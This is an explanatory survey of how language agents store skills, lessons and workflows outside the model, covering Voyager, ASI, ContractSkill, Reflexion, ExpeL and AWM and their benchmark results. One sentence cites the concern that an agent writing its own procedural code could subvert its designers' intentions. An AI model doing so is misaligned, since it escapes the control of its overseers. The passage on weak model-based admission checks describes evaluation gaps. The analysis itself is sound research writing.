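# Skill libraries and stored experience as procedural self-knowledge in language agents

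## Language agents and what they store outside the model

A language agent is a language model that runs in a loop with an environment such as a web browser, a file system or a game. At each turn, the model receives a text description of the situation and produces an action. Ordinary software carries out the action and returns the result to the model as text. The model is called the agent's base model.

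Since 2023, researchers have built agents that also keep something from one task for use in the next. Some save programs that worked. Others save step-by-step instructions, general rules in plain language, or the full record of an attempt, called a trajectory. This stored experience sits outside the model, in files or a database. After a few hundred tasks, the store looks much like a list of what the agent can do. A reliable list would be useful, because an agent that could tell in advance which tasks it will fail could decline them or ask for help. It is much less clear whether the store is such a list, and the answer depends on details of how these agents work.

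### From a model to an agent

A base model is a mathematical function that takes a stretch of text, called the context, and outputs probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word). Software draws a token using these probabilities, appends it to the text and calls the function again until the reply is complete. Training sets the billions of numbers, called weights, that determine what the function does. In most agents that keep stored experience, the weights never change after training. Each model also has a limit on how many tokens the context can contain.

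Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, described the loop in a form that many later agents share. If oₜ is the observation at step t and aₜ the action, the context at step t is the whole history so far,

cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ),

and the model chooses its next action with probability π(aₜ | cₜ). They also let the model write down thoughts. A thought changes nothing in the environment; it only lengthens the context, and so affects the actions that come after it. The weights of their model, Google's PaLM-540B, stayed frozen throughout. With one or two worked examples in the context it still beat systems that other researchers had trained on thousands of tasks, by 34 percentage points in one test environment and 10 in another. So a few paragraphs of the right text can do the work of a lot of training, at least sometimes. Written experience acts on a frozen model through this same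 channel.

The harness is the software around the model. De Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, gives four conditions for one. It must run a loop of reasoning, action and observation, give the model tools to perceive and alter an environment, manage what enters and leaves the context, and include some control that works even if the model doesn't follow instructions, such as a step limit or an automatic test. None of these conditions requires retraining the model. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reduces the harness's job to context management, in which the harness should supply "everything useful and nothing irrelevant or misleading" at every step. A harness with a large store of old notes can fall short of this ideal in many ways.

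### Why nothing carries over by itself

An agent can appear to learn within a single task. Suppose an agent in an online shop types a long query, gets no results, and tries a shorter one that works. The failed query stays in the context and makes a second long query less likely. When the task ends, the harness starts the next one with a fresh context, without the failed query. The model's weights haven't changed, so given the same shop and the same request, the model is just as likely to type the long query as it was the first time.

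As *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) notes, language models are stateless, meaning that nothing persists in the model from one call to the next. Even in the middle of a task, the model has access to its last action only because the harness sends the history again.

One way round this is to retrain the weights on past attempts, which is slow and expensive. The other is for the agent to write something down, which the harness can put back into a later context. The agent can't keep everything, because histories that run over many sessions outgrow any fixed window, as *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) also gives a reason to store procedures in particular: without them, a model often works out a long procedure afresh each time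 and does not always arrive at the same one.

### Write, retrieve, act, write again

*Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a general notation for agents with a store. Simplified to whole tasks, qₖ is the k-th task and Mₖ is what the store contains when that task arrives.

- Retrieve: mₖ = R(Mₖ, qₖ). A search procedure R picks out the entries that seem relevant.
- Act: τₖ = π(qₖ, mₖ). The agent attempts the task with those entries in its context, which produces a trajectory τₖ.
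- Write: Mₖ₊₁ = E(F(Mₖ, τₖ)). A procedure F turns the trajectory into candidate entries, and a procedure E fits them into the store by merging duplicates, resolving conflicts or discarding what looks useless.

The policy π has no index k because it is the same function on every task, so any improvement between tasks has to come through mₖ. An entry that R never retrieves has no effect. R can retrieve a wrong entry as easily as a right one, so many systems check entries before storing them, using a program test, a trial run, or an evaluation by a language model. Some agents retrieve once at the start of a task, and others retrieve at every step.

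R is usually an embedding search. An embedding model converts a text into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The standard measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u||v|), which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

In a made-up example with two numbers per vector, the new task "craft an iron pickaxe" has the vector (0.8, 0.3), and the store holds three entries.

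| Stored description | Vector | Cosine with the new task |
|---|---|---|
| Craft a stone shovel | (0.9, 0.2) | 0.99 |
| Smelt iron ore in a furnace | (0.5, 0.6) | 0.87 |
| Fight a zombie with a sword | (0.3, 0.9) | 0.63 |

For the first row, the sum is (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2) / (0.854 × 0.922) = 0.99. A harness that returns only the best match would return the shovel recipe. That recipe helps somewhat, but an iron pickaxe needs smelted iron, and the entry about smelting ranked second, so the search would have to return at least two entries to include it. Unless the designer sets a minimum score, the search also returns a result for every request, so a request for a sonnet would retrieve a Minecraft recipe. The score compares only descriptions and doesn't measure whether the stored procedure works.

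*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) uses this method in an agent that plays Minecraft and saves its skills as programs. A language model writes a short description of each program, and the embedding of that description is the program's search key. The query combines a rough plan for the new task with feedback from the game, and the five closest programs go into the context.

### Episodic, semantic and procedural memory

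Researchers classify stored experience using terms borrowed from psychology. The most common scheme is CoALA, a framework that Sumers and colleagues adapted from Soar, a design for general problem-solving software from the 1980s. CoALA separates working memory, which holds what the agent needs for its current decision, from three kinds of long-term memory.

Episodic memory holds experience from earlier decisions, such as past trajectories. Semantic memory holds the agent's knowledge "about the world and itself". Procedural memory holds ways of doing things, either implicitly in the model's weights or explicitly in the agent's code. An agent that has just heated a potato in a simulated kitchen could save the log of the attempt (episodic), the fact that this kitchen has a microwave beside the fridge (semantic), or a routine for heating any object (procedural).

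The boundaries between types of memory are not sharp in practice. A written instruction such as "check the price before buying" is text, like a stored fact, but it tells the agent what to do. CoALA classifies one early agent's written reflections as semantic memory and changes to an agent's prompt templates as procedural memory, though both end up as sentences in a context. Sumers and colleagues also consider writing to procedural memory considerably riskier than writing to episodic or semantic memory, because new code can introduce bugs or let an agent subvert its designers' intentions.

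In CoALA, an agent's knowledge about itself belongs to semantic memory, while its skills belong to procedural memory. A program that crafts a pickaxe is therefore stored separately from the statement "I can craft a pickaxe in nine worlds out of ten." Most skill libraries contain a great many such programs. Anyone who treats the library as a record of competence is proposing to infer statements about what the agent can do from the programs it has stored.

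### Six things that papers call a skill

A skill is generally a stored, reusable procedure for a class of tasks, and a skill library is a collection of skills with ways to add and find them. But papers use the word "skill" for very different things. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026) reviewed 124 papers on libraries that change over time, 103 of them from 2026, and found six senses of the word.

| Sense | What the store holds | How to check an entry |
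|---|---|---|
| Executable code | A program that the agent can call | Run it, against tests or in the environment |
| Written heuristic | A short lesson in plain language | Indirectly, by whether tasks that use it succeed |
| Skill package | A folder with an instruction file and optional scripts | Test the scripts; have a person or a model judge the text |
| Trained adapter | A small set of extra weights for one base model | Observe the model's behaviour |
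| Memory trace | A record of a past attempt, for reuse as an example | Indirectly, as with heuristics |
| Capability label | A declared role or ability | No check available |

Trained adapters are the exception to the rule that weights stay fixed, because they change the function the model computes. They work only with a compatible base model, and nobody can tell what an adapter does by reading it. Li treats memory traces as a borderline case and counts them as skills only if the agent can call on them in a definite way.

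Of the six, only a capability label consists entirely of a claim about what the agent can do. An entry such as "this agent is a database specialist" contains no procedure to run, correct or test. A program in a library can be run, but it does not include information about how often it works or for which agent.

A skill also differs from a tool, such as a search engine, which the agent can call but did not learn. Li distinguishes the two by history, so the same Python function is a tool if a developer supplied it, and a skill if the agent proposed it, revised it after failures and passed it through an admission check. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills*, distinguish them by content. For them, a skill consists of instructions, supporting resources such as scripts or templates, and conditions for when to apply it, whereas a tool specifies an operation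 but not when or how to use it.

The two definitions lead to different conclusions about skills that somebody else wrote. SkillsMP, a public platform in the same survey, lists more than 700,000 skills. An agent can install one in seconds, and by the second definition it then has the skill. But the entry is no evidence that the agent has ever carried out the procedure, so an inventory that mixes installed skills with those the agent developed through its own experience is a poor guide to what it has done successfully.

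### Where researchers test these agents

Four test environments recur in this research. Minecraft has no fixed goal, and the player explores randomly generated terrain, gathers materials and works up from wooden tools to diamond ones. ALFWorld, by Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020), is a text game of household chores with six types of task. It has 3,553 training tasks and 134 test tasks set in rooms not used in training. WebShop, by Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), is a simulated shop with 1.18 million real products, in which the agent must buy an item that fits a written request. A partial fit earns partial reward, but only a perfect score counts as success. WebArena, by Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), consists of working copies of a shop, a forum, a software-development site and a content management system, with 812 tasks and automatic checks on the outcome.

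WebArena's tasks come from 241 templates, with about 3.3 tasks per template. An agent that stores experience while it works through the benchmark will therefore repeatedly encounter tasks similar to ones it has already done, which may inflate the measured benefit of memory. The benchmark's checker also makes mistakes. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports an audit of 23 WebArena runs marked as failures, five of which had completed the task. The sample is small, but an agent that saved only the runs the checker passed would have discarded five working procedures.

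These environments are old for the field, but current models still fail many of their tasks. On WebArena, the best GPT-4 agent of 2023 completed 14.4% of tasks, while people completed 78.2%. *Web$hell* (2026) reports 67.9% for a GPT-5.6 model on WebArena-Verified, a later edition. On 140 WebShop instructions, *MIRIX-2.0* (2026) reports a success rate of 31.9% for GPT-6 Luna without memory and 37.4% with the best of three memory methods. ReasoningBank, another of the three, lowered the success rate below the no-memory baseline, and did the same on ALFWorld with both models tested.

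So an agent can perform worse with a store of past experience than with an empty one. This raises two questions. Does an inventory of procedures that once worked represent the agent's competence, so that someone could use it to predict which tasks the agent will complete? And how does the inventory change the agent's performance on new tasks, especially tasks unlike those the procedures came from?

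## Skills stored as programs

Programs are the easiest skills to check, because an agent can run one and look at the result. The first skill libraries also stored programs. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) traces their use in language agents to Voyager, which plays Minecraft. Voyager's base model is several generations old, but later systems have kept much of the agent's design.

### When a skill may start, what it does and when it stops

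Reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn from numerical rewards, had a precise definition of a skill long before language agents existed. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, called a course of action that can last many steps an option. An option has three parts, ⟨I, π, β⟩:

- The initiation set I contains the states of the environment in which the option may start.
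- The policy π gives the probability of each action in each state while the option runs.
- The termination condition β gives, for each state, the probability that the option stops there.

For a robot that opens doors, I contains the states in which a door is present, π covers reaching for the knob, grasping it and turning it, and β equals 1 once the door is open. In another example, a robot docks with its battery charger. I contains the states in which the charger is in sight, and β equals 1 when the robot has docked or has lost sight of the charger, so the option can stop because it worked or because it went wrong. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) states more generally that a skill having stopped does not establish that it had its intended effect.

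Sutton and colleagues also defined how an agent runs two options, a and b, in sequence. If option a stops in a state outside b's initiation set, the agent skips b. A chain of skills therefore works only if each skill leaves the environment in a state where the next can start.

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, apply this definition to language agents and add a fourth part, a callable interface with a name, parameters and return values. They also describe what fails when a part is missing. A skill can't be selected for the right situation if it has no condition for when it applies, and without a termination condition, the program that called it has no signal to resume.

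A stored function makes some of these parts explicit. Its body is the policy, and its name and parameters are the interface. It stops when it returns, which can happen after either success or failure. A plain function leaves out the initiation set. A programmer can add checks for the starting conditions to the body, but doesn't have to. One function in Voyager's library, mineTenCobbledDeepslateBelowY0, equips an iron pickaxe without checking that there is one, even though Voyager's instructions for writing code require such checks. The function works only if the character already has an iron pickaxe, and this requirement appears in neither its name nor its parameters.

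### How Voyager builds its library

Voyager controls a Minecraft character through JavaScript commands such as "mine this block" or "craft this item". It has no visual input and receives the state of the game as text. It uses the March 2023 version of GPT-4 for most of its work and the cheaper GPT-3.5 for smaller jobs. The examples in its prompts show most of the stages that one skill, craftWoodenPickaxe, goes through.

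Voyager first prompts GPT-4 for a task, such as "Craft 1 wooden pickaxe", based on the character's inventory, surroundings, health and position. Wang and colleagues call this step the automatic curriculum. The prompt includes an instruction to propose tasks that are new but not too hard, and lists of completed and failed tasks to help with this. It does not include the skill library. The prompt also rules out building, placing, planting and trading, because a model that can't see the screen would have trouble confirming the result. Voyager's library therefore tends to contain skills whose results appear in the character's status, usually as an item in the inventory.

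Next, another call to GPT-4 writes a function for the task. Its context includes the basic commands and the five programs from the embedding search. The harness runs the function and returns any programming errors and any messages from the game, such as a notice that the character needs two more planks.

A separate call to GPT-4 then evaluates the result, given the task and the character's state after the program has run, and returns a verdict and a critique. In one example from the prompt, the character has a crafting table, six spruce planks and four sticks, but no pickaxe. GPT-4 returns a verdict of failure and a critique advising that the pickaxe be crafted from three planks and two sticks. The critique is added to the context for writing the next version of the program. After four rounds without success, the agent adds the task to its list of failed tasks and gets another from the curriculum.

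If the verdict is success, the harness adds the task to the completed list and stores the program under the embedding of the program's description. When Voyager's developers tested the skill search on 309 cases, the correct skill came first 80.2% of the time and was among the top five 96.5% of the time.

An example program called mineCobblestone reuses the pickaxe skill. It first checks the inventory for a wooden pickaxe and calls craftWoodenPickaxe if there is none. It then explores for up to 60 seconds until it finds stone, and mines eight blocks. The call to the older skill replaces a precondition, since the character no longer needs to own a pickaxe beforehand as long as craftWoodenPickaxe works. The program prints a message and returns both when it succeeds and when craftWoodenPickaxe fails.

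### What the admission check can miss

Voyager decides whether to admit a skill by having GPT-4 judge the character's state after the program runs. Li's survey lists this check as a unit test, a term that usually means a fixed program with a known correct answer. GPT-4 is given neither the skill's program nor the inventory from before the run. In one of the evaluator's examples, rotten flesh in the inventory is enough evidence that the character has killed a zombie, so a character that had carried the flesh since an earlier fight would also pass.

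The evaluator could also fail a working program, because it sometimes did not count spider string as evidence that the character had beaten a spider. The curriculum has produced errors too, such as a task that called for a copper sword, which did not exist in the game. An impossible task like this would end up on the list of failed tasks, which the prompt introduces as "Failed tasks that are too hard".

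Even when the check on a new program is correct, it covers only one run. craftWoodenPlanks, one of five library programs that the Voyager paper prints in full, has a bug that a successful run can easily hide. The program searches the inventory for a log and, if there is none, calls another skill to fetch one. It doesn't repeat the search afterwards, so it still has an empty result and tries to craft planks without a wood type. The library stores the program as a general skill for making planks, but it works only if the character already has a log, which was presumably the case when it passed the check.

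### What Voyager's experiments found

Wang and colleagues ran each condition three times, with a limit of 160 iterations (rounds of writing and running code). Voyager found 63 different items on average (63, 58 and 67 in the three runs). AutoGPT, a tool that splits a goal into subgoals, found 11, 22 and 25. The comparison somewhat favours Voyager, because the researchers had to adapt the other agents to Minecraft and gave them no curriculum, only the instruction to explore and collect as many items as possible.

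Voyager's developers also removed parts of the agent one at a time. With a random curriculum, the number of items it discovered fell by 93%. Without self-verification, it fell by 73%. Without the skill library, progress levelled off in the later stages. These figures don't isolate the quality of the stored skills. The random curriculum drew from 101 items in any order, so diamond equipment could come up before the character had a wooden tool. Without self-verification, Voyager spent four rounds on every task, including those it had solved in the first round, which left time for only 40 tasks.

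Two further tests are more directly relevant to the library. In the first, the researchers counted the iterations Voyager needed to reach each level of Minecraft's tools. In the second, they emptied the character's inventory, placed the character in a new world and gave Voyager four tasks it had not practised, with a limit of 50 iterations. The table gives the average number of iterations, with the number of successful runs in brackets.

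| Goal | With library | Without library |
|---|---|---|
| Wooden tool | 6 ± 2 (3 of 3) | 7 ± 2 (3 of 3) |
| Stone tool | 11 ± 2 (3 of 3) | 9 ± 4 (3 of 3) |
| Iron tool | 21 ± 7 (3 of 3) | 29 ± 11 (3 of 3) |
| Diamond tool | 102 (1 of 3) | none (0 of 3) |
| New world: diamond pickaxe | 19 ± 3 (3 of 3) | 36 (2 of 3) |
| New world: golden sword | 18 ± 7 (3 of 3) | 30 ± 9 (3 of 3) |
| New world: lava bucket | 21 ± 5 (3 of 3) | 27 ± 9 (3 of 3) |
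| New world: compass | 18 ± 2 (3 of 3) | 26 ± 3 (3 of 3) |

For the first three tool levels, the library made little difference compared with the variation between runs. The only diamond tool came from a run with the library, but one success in three runs is weak evidence. In the new world, Voyager succeeded in 12 of 12 attempts with the library and 11 of 12 without it, so the library's main benefit there was saving iterations, on all four tasks. This is plausible because all four tasks require finding and smelting iron, which Voyager had practised many times.

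The abstract of the Voyager paper contrasts this result with other techniques that "struggle to generalize". That is true of ReAct, AutoGPT and a third agent, Reflexion, which solved none of the four tasks, but not of Voyager without its library. AutoGPT succeeded in 0 of 12 attempts on its own and 4 of 12 with Voyager's library. This may be the paper's best evidence that the stored programs are useful in themselves, because AutoGPT didn't help write them.

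### Programs for web tasks

Wang, Gandhi and colleagues (2025), in *Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks*, applied the idea to websites and made the admission check stricter. Their method, Agent Skill Induction (ASI), works through WebArena's tasks one after another without access to the benchmark's own scores. A single model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, acts, evaluates and writes the skills. After each task, ASI goes through the following steps:

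1. The model judges whether the attempt succeeded. If not, ASI discards it.
2. ASI removes steps that caused errors and shortens the agent's written thoughts.
3. The model writes one or more functions that bundle several clicks and keystrokes, and rewrites the attempt so that it calls them.
4. ASI deletes every basic action after the last call to a new function.
5. The harness runs what is left on the website, and the agent completes the task from there.
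6. ASI stores the functions if the model judges the task solved, the run called at least one new function, and every such call changed the page.

Step 4 removes the original attempt's final answer from the test. In one task, the agent originally searched a shop's reviews for the word "satisfied" and ended by sending the answer, "2", to the user. If that last action stayed in, the test would produce the right answer even if the new search function did nothing. With it removed, the agent has to get the answer from the page that the function opened.

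Few functions pass, so ASI added skills after only 15.6% of the attempts it used for induction. Agent Workflow Memory (AWM), which stores written workflows without running them, added some after 31.4%. ASI completed 40.4% of WebArena's tasks, compared with 36.3% for AWM and 32.7% for the same agent without stored skills. The paper's headline gains of 23.5% over the agent without skills and 11.3% over AWM are relative, and correspond to 7.7 and 4.1 percentage points. On tasks that span several websites, ASI and the agent without skills both completed 20.8%.

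The gain could come from the test or from having skills in a form the agent can execute. An experiment on the shopping site separates the two:

| What the agent receives | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Untested skills, as text | 32.6% |
| Tested skills, as program code to read | 36.4% |
| Tested skills, rewritten as text | 39.0% |
| Tested skills, as functions to call | 40.1% |

Testing accounts for most of the difference. Skills that passed the test and were then converted back to plain text scored only 1.1 points below the callable functions. An agent with untested text skills scored the same on that site as one with no skills. Code that the agent could read but not call did worse than text, partly because the agent kept trying to call it.

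Callable functions have a clearer advantage on long tasks, where one call replaces many clicks. The researchers wrote some of these tasks themselves and scored the agent by the share of checkpoints it reached. On the shopping site, it reached 100% of the checkpoints with ASI, 68.3% with AWM and 41.7% without skills. Changing a billing and a shipping address took 4 steps with ASI and 27 with AWM, while the agent without skills ran out of its 50 steps.

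The researchers also tested the skills from WebArena's copies on real websites, with ten queries per site. Success rose from 80% to 90% on Target, from 40% to 76.7% on Reddit and from 63.3% to 93.3% on Google Maps, although AWM reached 100% on Google Maps. On Target, the product search function still worked, but the sorting function failed because it picks an entry from a drop-down menu and Target opens a sidebar instead. The agent could often spot the mismatch and rarely called the outdated function. This judgement came from the base model, as the function contains no condition that restricts it to sites with a drop-down menu.

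### Preconditions and postconditions

Classical planning formalisms such as STRIPS, which dates from the early 1970s, addressed this by giving every action preconditions, which must be true before it starts, and effects, which are true once it has worked. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* warns against equating preconditions and effects with the parts of an option. In particular, β covers every way of stopping, while an effect describes only success.

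Several systems from 2026 attach this information to each skill:

- In *SKILL-DISCO* (2026), every function declares its preconditions, postconditions and side effects, and must return a value for whether it succeeded.
- *SkillOps* (2026) adds a list of known failure modes and a validator, a piece of code that checks the skill's output. A skill without a validator has what the paper calls a "validation gap".
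- The robot skills in *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026) have named exits, so the calling program can tell different ways of stopping apart.

In *ContractSkill*, Lu, Zuo and colleagues (2026) tested how much a stated contract helps. A model first drafts a skill for a web task, and their system converts the draft into a structured record with a goal, preconditions, steps, postconditions, rules for recovery and conditions for stopping. Each step also has its own check. For example, after the agent types into a form field, the field must contain the typed text. Ordinary software runs these checks on the page's address, text and form values, so no model has to judge the result.

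When a run fails, the software reports which step failed and how, and the system changes only that part. If an element is missing from the page, the system replaces the description used to find it. If the page was in the wrong state, the system adds the missing precondition, so some of a skill's preconditions come from its own failed runs. In one case, a skill found the right forum post but stopped before opening it. The repair added only a click and an answer.

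Lu and colleagues compared success rates under three conditions on VisualWebArena, a benchmark related to WebArena with tasks that involve images, and on MiniWoB, a set of small artificial web pages.

| Benchmark and model | No skill | Self-written skill | Repaired contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisualWebArena, GLM-4.6V | 12.5% | 9.4% | 28.1% |
| VisualWebArena, Qwen3.5-Plus | 28.1% | 10.9% | 37.5% |
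| MiniWoB, GLM-4.6V | 61.5% | 66.5% | 77.5% |
| MiniWoB, Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.5% | 60.5% | 81.0% |

On the realistic benchmark, agents did worse with an unrepaired self-written skill than with no skill. With GLM-4.6V, agents that followed such a skill took about 2 steps per task, compared with about 13 without a skill. They followed a wrong procedure and stopped before they could discover the mistake.

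The same kind of check guided the repairs and determined the final score, which gave the repaired skills an advantage that has little to do with contracts. A control on MiniWoB partly addresses this concern. When the model could freely rewrite a failed skill as text, success was only 62.0% with GLM-4.6V and 60.5% with Qwen3.5-Plus, so a second chance alone doesn't explain the gain. The experiments covered only single skills and don't show whether contracts help an agent choose among hundreds of stored ones.

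### Other changes since Voyager

*Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) credits Voyager with having "set the pattern" for such libraries. Later designers have changed most of the details. Some no longer have the agent write its own library. Odyssey, another Minecraft agent, starts with 223 skills that its developers supplied, some of them from Voyager. Others made admission harder. Teach and Grow, a robot system, admits a skill only after it passes a test from held-out starting states, a kind of test that could have exposed the bug in craftWoodenPlanks. ASPIRE, in which several coding agents share one library, admits a repair only if a fresh agent can reproduce its success on the original task.

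Voyager's algorithm also has no step for removing a skill or for recording what happens when a later program uses it. *SKILLGRAPH* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps such a record, though its skills are short texts and it also trains the model's weights. The system counts each skill's uses and successes. Links between skills record which ones must come first, and the agent gains access to harder skills only when the average success rate at the current level is high enough. The system stops retrieving a skill if its success rate is below 15% after at least 20 uses.

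## Lessons, workflows and instruction packages

Most agents that store experience store it as text rather than programs. Text is harder to check than a program, but it can include warnings about approaches that failed, which a library of working programs leaves out. A model can also follow half of a written procedure and improvise the rest, while a function usually runs to its end. In ASI's experiment on a WebArena shop, tested skills performed almost as well when rewritten as text as they did as callable functions.

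### Reflections on a failed attempt

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) uses written feedback to help an agent do better on its next try at the same task. An actor attempts the task and an evaluator scores the attempt. If the attempt fails, a language model receives the trajectory, the score and any earlier reflections, and writes a new reflection, which is a short explanation of what went wrong and what to do instead. The agent then starts the task again with the reflection in its context. It usually keeps no more than three reflections.

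The evaluator can be simple. ALFWorld reports only whether a task is complete, so Reflexion uses a rule under which the agent gives up and reflects if it has repeated an action with the same result more than three times or has taken more than 30 actions. With this rule and GPT-3 as the base model, Reflexion solved 130 of 134 household tasks over 12 trials, 22 percentage points more than ReAct. ReAct could also start again after a failure, but it stopped improving after six or seven trials. Many of its failures began when it acted as though it was holding an object that it had never picked up, and the reflections removed almost all of these errors.

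The figure of 130 out of 134 includes tasks solved on any of several attempts, so it isn't comparable with the success rate of an agent that gets one try.

Shinn and colleagues also tested whether the explanation helps more than the record of the failure alone. They used questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from more than one Wikipedia article, and gave the model the relevant passages. It got 61% right at first, and Reflexion raised this by 14 points. Accuracy was 8 points higher with reflections than with only the last trajectory in the context. In this experiment, the agent found out after every attempt whether its answer matched the correct one. Many deployed agents have no such signal, and even with one, an agent can blame the wrong step in its reflection.

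Reflexion doesn't carry anything over to other tasks. A note that the spatula wasn't in the second drawer is useful only in that kitchen.

### How ExpeL writes rules

*ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang et al., 2024) extended this idea from retries to new tasks. Its agent first practises on a set of training tasks, with up to three Reflexion-style retries for each, and saves every trajectory, including failures. For each task it failed and then solved, the agent has a failed and a successful attempt that differ only in what it did.

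Next, GPT-4 goes through the saved trajectories in small batches and edits a list of rules, which starts out empty. (Zhao and colleagues call the rules "insights".) Some batches pair a failed attempt with a successful one at the same task, and GPT-4's job is to work out what made the difference. Others contain several successes on different tasks, up to eight at a time, and GPT-4 looks for good practice that they share. For each batch it can make up to four changes, using these operations:

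- ADD puts a new rule on the list with an importance count of two.
- EDIT rewrites a rule and raises its count by one.
- UPVOTE raises the count of a relevant rule by one.
- DOWNVOTE lowers the count by one. The prompt reserves it for rules that contradict or duplicate other rules.

Successful attempts can include poor decisions, so GPT-4 will sometimes write a bad rule. A rule is deleted when its count reaches zero. GPT-4 can apply only one operation per batch to an existing rule, so removing a new rule takes at least two batches.

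The following history is invented, but the rule resembles one that ExpeL wrote for ALFWorld.

| What GPT-4 reads | Operation | Rule afterwards | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A failed and a successful search for a pan | ADD | Look for pans on the stove burners | 2 |
| A failed and a successful search for a knife | EDIT | Look for an item where people normally use it | 3 |
| Eight successes, most of which began in a likely place | UPVOTE | No change | 4 |
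| Four later batches, after another rule, "Check likely places first", has joined the list | DOWNVOTE, four times | Deleted | 0 |

This rule was sound, and GPT-4 removed it only because another rule covered the same ground. A bad rule could also collect upvotes, because the agent gathers all its trajectories before GPT-4 writes any rules, so GPT-4 never sees an attempt that used them. The importance count therefore measures how often GPT-4 approved of a rule, not whether the rule helped. The filter for duplicates isn't very strict either. Three of the 20 rules in ExpeL's published list for ALFWorld are versions of "look in likely places first".

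Most of the rules describe the environment or give general advice, but a few come close to describing the agent. For example, one rule for ALFWorld is to limit consecutive thoughts without an action, to avoid running out of steps. This rule is useful only to an agent that tends to think too long, but it doesn't include how often that happened or on which tasks.

### ExpeL's results

At test time, the agent gets one attempt at each task. Its context contains the whole list of rules and the most similar successful trajectories from training. An embedding search selects these trajectories, two for ALFWorld and WebShop and up to six for HotpotQA. The agent was GPT-3.5. Zhao and colleagues trained on half of the tasks and tested on the other half, then swapped the halves.

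Compared with ReAct, success rose from 28% to 39% on HotpotQA and from 40% to 59% on ALFWorld. On WebShop, the agent reached 37% with only the rules and 38% with only the trajectories, and did better with both. *Memp* (Fang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) likewise got its best ALFWorld results by storing trajectories together with general scripts distilled from them.

On ALFWorld, ExpeL solved 59% of tasks in one attempt, while Reflexion solved 54% after three retries. On HotpotQA, ExpeL scored 39% and Reflexion 40%. So experience from other tasks can help as much as several retries at the current one.

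In one ALFWorld task, ReAct looked for a pan on the countertops and in the cabinets and drawers, and failed. ExpeL started with the stove burners and found the pan on the second one. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the rule about where people use things may have influenced ExpeL's search.

Some variations show how much the details of writing and retrieval matter:

| Variation | Benchmark | Success rate |
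|---|---|---|
| ReAct, with no stored experience | HotpotQA | 28% |
| GPT-4 also reads the reflections when it writes the rules | HotpotQA | 29% |
| GPT-3.5 writes the rules | HotpotQA | 32% |
| The researchers write the rules | HotpotQA | 32% |
| Full ExpeL | HotpotQA | 39% |
| ReAct, with no stored experience | ALFWorld | 40% |
| Randomly chosen past successes | ALFWorld | 42.5% |
| Full ExpeL, with similar past successes | ALFWorld | 59% |

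Giving GPT-4 the reflections as extra material removed nearly all of the gain. Zhao and colleagues suspect that some of the reflections were false and led to bad rules. The researchers also wrote their own rules after carefully studying the agent's mistakes, but these did worse than GPT-4's. One hand-written list on one benchmark doesn't show that models generally write better rules than people.

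### The transfer test from HotpotQA to FEVER

Zhao and colleagues also tried rules from one type of task on another. In FEVER, the agent decides whether Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it or doesn't contain enough information. HotpotQA has questions instead of claims, but the agent uses the same tool to search Wikipedia in both.

GPT-4 first rewrote the HotpotQA rules as one paragraph of advice for FEVER, with or without seeing a few worked FEVER examples. ReAct succeeded on 63% of the claims without any advice, 65% with advice written without the examples, and 70% with advice adapted to the examples. The difference between 63% and 65% is within the margin of error.

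The 7-point gain is evidence that rules can be useful beyond the tasks they came from, but it is less clear how different the new tasks can be. Much of the advice is about searching, such as using synonyms or splitting a claim into parts, and both tasks involve searching. The experiment also had no condition in which GPT-4 wrote advice from the FEVER examples alone, so some of the gain could come from having a stronger model look at the examples and write instructions for a weaker one, with no help from HotpotQA.

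### Workflows with variables

A rule such as "check likely places first" leaves the agent to work out the individual steps. In *Agent Workflow Memory* (AWM), Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024) kept the steps and removed the details specific to one task. An AWM workflow has a description of its goal and a series of steps. Each step includes a short description of the current web page, the reasoning behind the next action, and the action itself.

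Few users will ever repeat an exact request such as "Buy dry cat food on Amazon and deliver to my address". AWM therefore prompts a language model to extract smaller routines from the completed task that are likely to recur, such as searching for a product on Amazon. The model also replaces specific details with variables, so "dry cat food" becomes {product-name}. The next agent to read the workflow fills in what its own user wants.

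AWM comes in two versions. The offline version starts from worked examples prepared by people or models. It puts all the examples for one website into a single prompt, extracts a set of workflows and leaves the set unchanged. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) points out that offline methods spread the computation used for learning over many later uses, which suits an agent that works repeatedly in the same stable environment. The online version needs no examples. After each task, a language model judges whether the attempt succeeded, and AWM turns the attempts judged successful into workflows for the next task. If the model judges a failed attempt successful, AWM stores a faulty workflow.

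Workflows can build on each other. On WebArena's map site, the agent first learned to find a place by its name. Later it had to find a place's zip code, so it followed the first few steps of that workflow, added the rest, and stored the longer routine as a new workflow.

On WebArena, AWM with GPT-4 completed 35.5% of tasks, compared with 23.5% for the best earlier agent without hand-written knowledge of the sites and 33.0% for an agent with 14 workflows written by human experts. Most of the improvement came within the first 40 or so tasks on a site.

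To find out how much of this benefit came from near-repeats of the same task, Wang and colleagues also ran AWM on a subset with only one task per WebArena template. AWM completed 33.2% of these tasks, while a comparable agent without workflows completed 20.5%, so the benefit doesn't depend on repeated templates.

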